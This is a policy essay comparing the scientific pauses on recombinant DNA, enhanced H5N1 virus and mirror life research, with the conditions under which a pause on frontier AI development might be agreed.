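By 1973 scientists could insert DNA from one organism into bacteria, which then copied it. Some feared that such bacteria could carry genes from tumour viruses or resist antibiotics, and might spread if they escaped. In April 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg met seven other scientists at MIT to discuss what to do, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

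The result was *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter in *Science* that July in which Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists to put off two types of experiment until someone had tried to evaluate the hazards. Time's *Doomsday* describes these as experiments with animal tumour viruses and experiments that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. The eleven signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had helped invent the technique and so had a good deal to lose.

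Berg later objected to the word "moratorium". In the DNA Learning Center's *The moratorium letter regarding risky experiments, Paul Berg*, he explains that the group thought only certain experiments might be dangerous. Many scientists protested even this limited request, but everyone seems to have complied.

In February 1975 about 150 scientists, along with some lawyers, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They replaced the moratorium with graded containment. Experiments that seemed riskier required more secure laboratories and weaker bacteria, which would die if they escaped. The scientists continued to put off a few experiments they thought too dangerous for any available laboratory.

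The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines based on these principles in 1976. It began relaxing them in the late 1970s as scientists gained experience and the feared accidents did not happen. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing the guidelines.

The moratorium therefore lasted about seven months, or two years if counted up to the NIH guidelines, as in Grady's *Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu* (2012). It ended when scientists agreed on how to do the experiments safely, as Berg's group had said it should. They had delayed a few experiments and could then go ahead with nearly all of them.

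### The voluntary pause on bird flu research

H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread between people. In 2011 two groups submitted papers on versions of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands led one group, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, in the United States and Japan, led the other. *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* explains that the groups were looking for genetic warning signs that health officials could watch for in wild viruses. An American advisory board asked the journals to leave out details that someone could misuse, then changed its mind in March 2012.

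By then 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, had announced a 60-day pause on any work that could make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals and on experiments with the live ferret viruses they already had. CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012) reports that the advisory board's chair, Paul Keim, had promoted the idea to Fouchier and Kawaoka, modeling it partly on the recombinant DNA moratorium. Fouchier said, "It's a pity that it has come to this," and acknowledged a worry that governments might otherwise step in.

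The researchers wanted time for discussion but did not specify what would have to happen before they resumed. *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka, 2012) appeared that October, when countries still disagreed about containment. Dutch advisers accepted an enhanced version of the second-highest level of laboratory security, while Canada required the highest.

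In January 2013, a year after the pause began, 40 researchers declared it over. In their letter, *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*, they argued that such a virus might emerge in nature anyway and that "the benefits of this work outweigh the risks". The pause had lasted six times as long as promised, so it was more than symbolic. But the people who wanted to do the experiments also decided when to resume them, and they had not persuaded their critics.

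### The American funding pause

Accidents reopened the dispute in 2014. American government laboratories shipped live anthrax by mistake, contaminated samples of a milder flu virus with H5N1, and found forgotten vials of smallpox virus. The accidents showed that even the best laboratories make mistakes, though none involved a virus that scientists had made more dangerous.

*The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) describes how scientists then divided into two camps. The Cambridge Working Group wanted to curtail the creation of potential pandemic viruses until someone had measured the risks and benefits and looked for safer methods. Scientists for Science, a group that included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that the research was essential and that laboratories could do it safely.

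On 17 October 2014 the White House stopped funding research that was likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. Agencies could make exceptions for urgent work. The pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended it for NIH on 19 December 2017.

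During the pause, the government held two symposia and paid a contractor for a long analysis of risks and benefits. It lifted the pause because it had a new procedure for reviewing proposals, not because it had found the experiments safe. Scientists who had opposed the experiments in 2014 had no particular reason to change their minds.

The procedure also reviewed very few proposals, only four in about seven years according to Epstein. Reviewers approved two with changes, allowed only the less risky parts of the third and rejected the fourth. Yet in a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 said their institutions did research that might create the kind of virus the rules covered. Either many of them had misunderstood the definition or most of this research was not being reviewed.

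### Why both sides could claim safety

Everyone in this dispute wanted to prevent pandemics. If asked, most virologists would presumably have said that research on preventing pandemics deserved more priority, but no one could have inferred from that answer whether they wanted Fouchier's experiments to continue.

A simple inequality shows what they disagreed about. Let *n* be the chance that a virus causes a pandemic naturally, *r* the fraction of that risk the research would remove, and *e* the chance that the research itself causes a pandemic through an accident or misuse. Ignoring differences in how severe the pandemics would be, the research makes people safer if

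*n* × *r* > *e*

Suppose the risk of a natural pandemic over ten years is 2%, and the research would reduce it by 0.1 percentage points. The research is then worth doing if it has a 0.05% chance of causing a pandemic, but not if the chance is 0.2%. These figures are invented, and the two sides never agreed on real ones. Scientists for Science argued that such analyses "are difficult to assess accurately". That is true, but the difficulty weakens the case for the experiments as much as the case against them.

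The inequality also explains the US health department's 2013 rule that it would fund work on an enhanced H5N1 virus only if nature could produce the same virus. If *n* is practically zero, the research has almost nothing to protect against, so even a tiny chance of an accident is too much. Epstein calls this the "No Blue Sky" principle and criticises the government's 2024 policy for leaving it out.

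### From a pause to a prohibition

The most recent halt came from the president, whose executive order of 5 May 2025, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties, and the order covers work that could make a disease agent more harmful. NIH stopped accepting applications for such research two days after the order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

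The order gave officials 120 days to write a permanent policy, but they took 441. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for seven kinds of work, including making an agent more transmissible or more resistant to treatment. An independent body reviews borderline proposals and may audit up to a quarter of researchers' declarations that their work is not covered. Violators can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Stopping privately funded research would require a new law.

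The suspension continues until agencies have issued guidance and set up the reviews. A Chinese report, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), counts 40 suspended projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

Both sides again gave safety as their reason. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director says the prohibited research can "significantly endanger American lives". The American Society for Microbiology replied that stopping it would make the country less able to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would rather invest in safer facilities and training, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. NTI campaigns against biological threats, but its *Executive Order on Safety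 and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise* had made a similar complaint about the 2025 order.

Even the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter rules, thinks officials could apply the policy in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive", as quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The definition allows for this range. It covers work that could seriously harm society, but according to a footnote, reviewers should weigh this against any help the work gives in developing treatments. For each project, reviewers will therefore have to settle the question that divided scientists in 2014.

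### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. Life on Earth uses almost entirely left-handed amino acids in its proteins and right-handed sugars in its DNA. A mirror bacterium would have the opposite forms throughout. Immune systems and the viruses that infect bacteria both recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might multiply with little to stop it.

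Nobody has made a mirror organism. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, thinks scientists might be able to make one in 10 to 30 years, while *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives a range of 10 to 50 years.

*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and 35 co-authors, December 2024) argued that nobody should create mirror organisms without compelling evidence that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. It also opposed research aimed at creating them. Kate Adamala had previously worked towards mirror cells, and Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* reports that the group included recipients of a $3 million government grant from 2019 to design and build them. Some of these scientists were therefore asking the world to stop work they had wanted to do, which is better evidence of sincerity than a survey answer.

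A wider group of researchers, funders and policymakers later signed an appeal with much the same condition. Some of the signatories argue in Think Global Health that scientists' self-restraint is not enough and that governments need to act before anyone can build a mirror bacterium. The American policy of July 2026 includes mirror organisms in its ban on federal funding. But no government had outlawed creating them by September 2026, and scientists disagreed about whether to have a ban yet.

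Few people defend creating mirror life. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) quotes the biologist John Glass as saying that "pretty much everyone agrees" on this. Researchers disagree about where work towards it should stop. Mirror-image molecules might make good medicines because the body breaks many of them down slowly, and a mirror version of the cell's protein-making machinery could produce them cheaply. Building that machinery would also be a large step towards a mirror bacterium. Some researchers fear that an early ban would block useful chemistry. Others want one because they fear that by the time a mirror bacterium is within reach, too many people will be able to make it.

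The inequality shows why agreement was easier here than on bird flu. Ordinary bacteria could not plausibly evolve into mirror ones, so *n* is practically zero unless someone builds one, and nobody can claim that making a mirror bacterium would protect people from nature. But the agreement has not yet had a hard test, because most of its supporters never planned to make a mirror cell, and those who did gave up something that was probably still decades away.

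### Five conditions for agreeing to stop

| | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Enhanced viruses | Mirror life | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People able to do it | Few, but increasing | Probably dozens of institutions in the US | Nobody yet | Thousands, mostly at a few companies |
| Commercial stakes | None yet | Low | Low for organisms, higher for molecules | Enormous |
| Clarity of the harm | Plausible but uncertain | Clear, though its likelihood is disputed | Widely accepted in theory | Disputed |
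| Checking compliance | Scientists knew one another's work | Mostly through grants | Mostly through grants | Possible for large data centres |
| Safer substitute | Weakened bacteria | Partial and disputed | Mirror molecules without a living cell | Partial |

Three biological cases are too few to prove which conditions matter most, but they suggest that involving few people and little money is not enough for scientists to agree. Research on enhanced viruses met both conditions reasonably well, and virologists still did not agree.

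The ferret experiments lacked a substitute that both sides accepted. Berg's colleagues could do most of their planned experiments in weakened bacteria, and chemists can study mirror molecules without building a mirror cell. Critics of the ferret experiments thought other methods could answer the important questions, but Fouchier and Kawaoka disagreed. If they were right, stopping the experiments would avoid the danger but also give up the protection the research could provide.

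Timing also matters because it affects several of the conditions. When scientists met at Asilomar, there had "as yet been no practical application" of the new techniques, according to the *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975). The next year Boyer co-founded Genentech to sell medicines made with these techniques. Scientists seeking a moratorium on the same experiments in 1980 would have had to contend with investors.

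### How frontier AI compares

Most of the thousands of people who work on frontier AI work for a handful of companies, so fewer organisations would have to agree than in virology. If each organisation independently had a 95% chance of keeping an agreement, the chance that all of them kept it would be about 77% with five organisations and 8% with fifty. In practice their decisions would not be independent, because one company that broke the agreement would give the others a reason to do the same. Powerful open-weight models would also increase the number of organisations that have to take part.

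AI differs most from the biological cases in its commercial stakes. In 2025, the four big technology companies' capital spending was more than 100,000 times the 2019 grant for mirror cells. A government can stop most academic biology by withholding grants, as the United States did in 2014 and 2025. AI companies pay for their own research, so governments would need laws to stop it. American biosecurity policy has not managed to cover private research.

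The harm from AI is also less clear. Virologists disagreed about how likely an accident was, but they agreed that a deadly, highly transmissible flu would kill many people. AI experts disagree about whether advanced systems would have dangerous aims at all. A frightening accident might narrow that disagreement. Laboratory accidents in 2014 prompted a pause in virology, but they did not produce lasting agreement.

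**Checking compliance may be easier for AI than for biology, at least for now.** A small laboratory could secretly work on a virus, but training a frontier model requires large data centres that use a lot of electricity. This advantage shrinks as better algorithms reduce the computation needed. Monitoring also requires access for inspectors, which no agreement yet provides.

More capable general AI models have substitutes for some purposes. People could get many of the benefits from existing models and from narrow systems that only design drugs, while researchers studied the models they already had. These substitutes would not satisfy a company that wants the best general model or a government that wants a military lead. Some safety researchers would also object, since they think they need more capable models to study, much as Fouchier thought he needed more transmissible viruses.

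Developers who fear a less careful rival also argue much as the flu researchers did in 2013, that the danger is coming anyway and it is better to be prepared. In the inequality, *n* becomes the chance that someone else builds a dangerous system. But AI developers and governments can negotiate with their rivals, which the flu researchers could not do with nature. If all of them agreed to stop and could check that the others had, *n* would fall, and so would the value of building the system first.

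The biologists' agreements covered specific kinds of work and did not slow biology as a whole. Berg's group asked for a delay to two types of experiment, and Adamala's group opposed one kind of organism. The AI Impacts survey asked about the speed of global AI progress, which covers everything from medical imaging to superintelligence, and researchers split three ways. They might agree much more about pausing a specific kind of work, such as letting AI systems design their successors without human review, especially if they were also told what would allow the work to resume.
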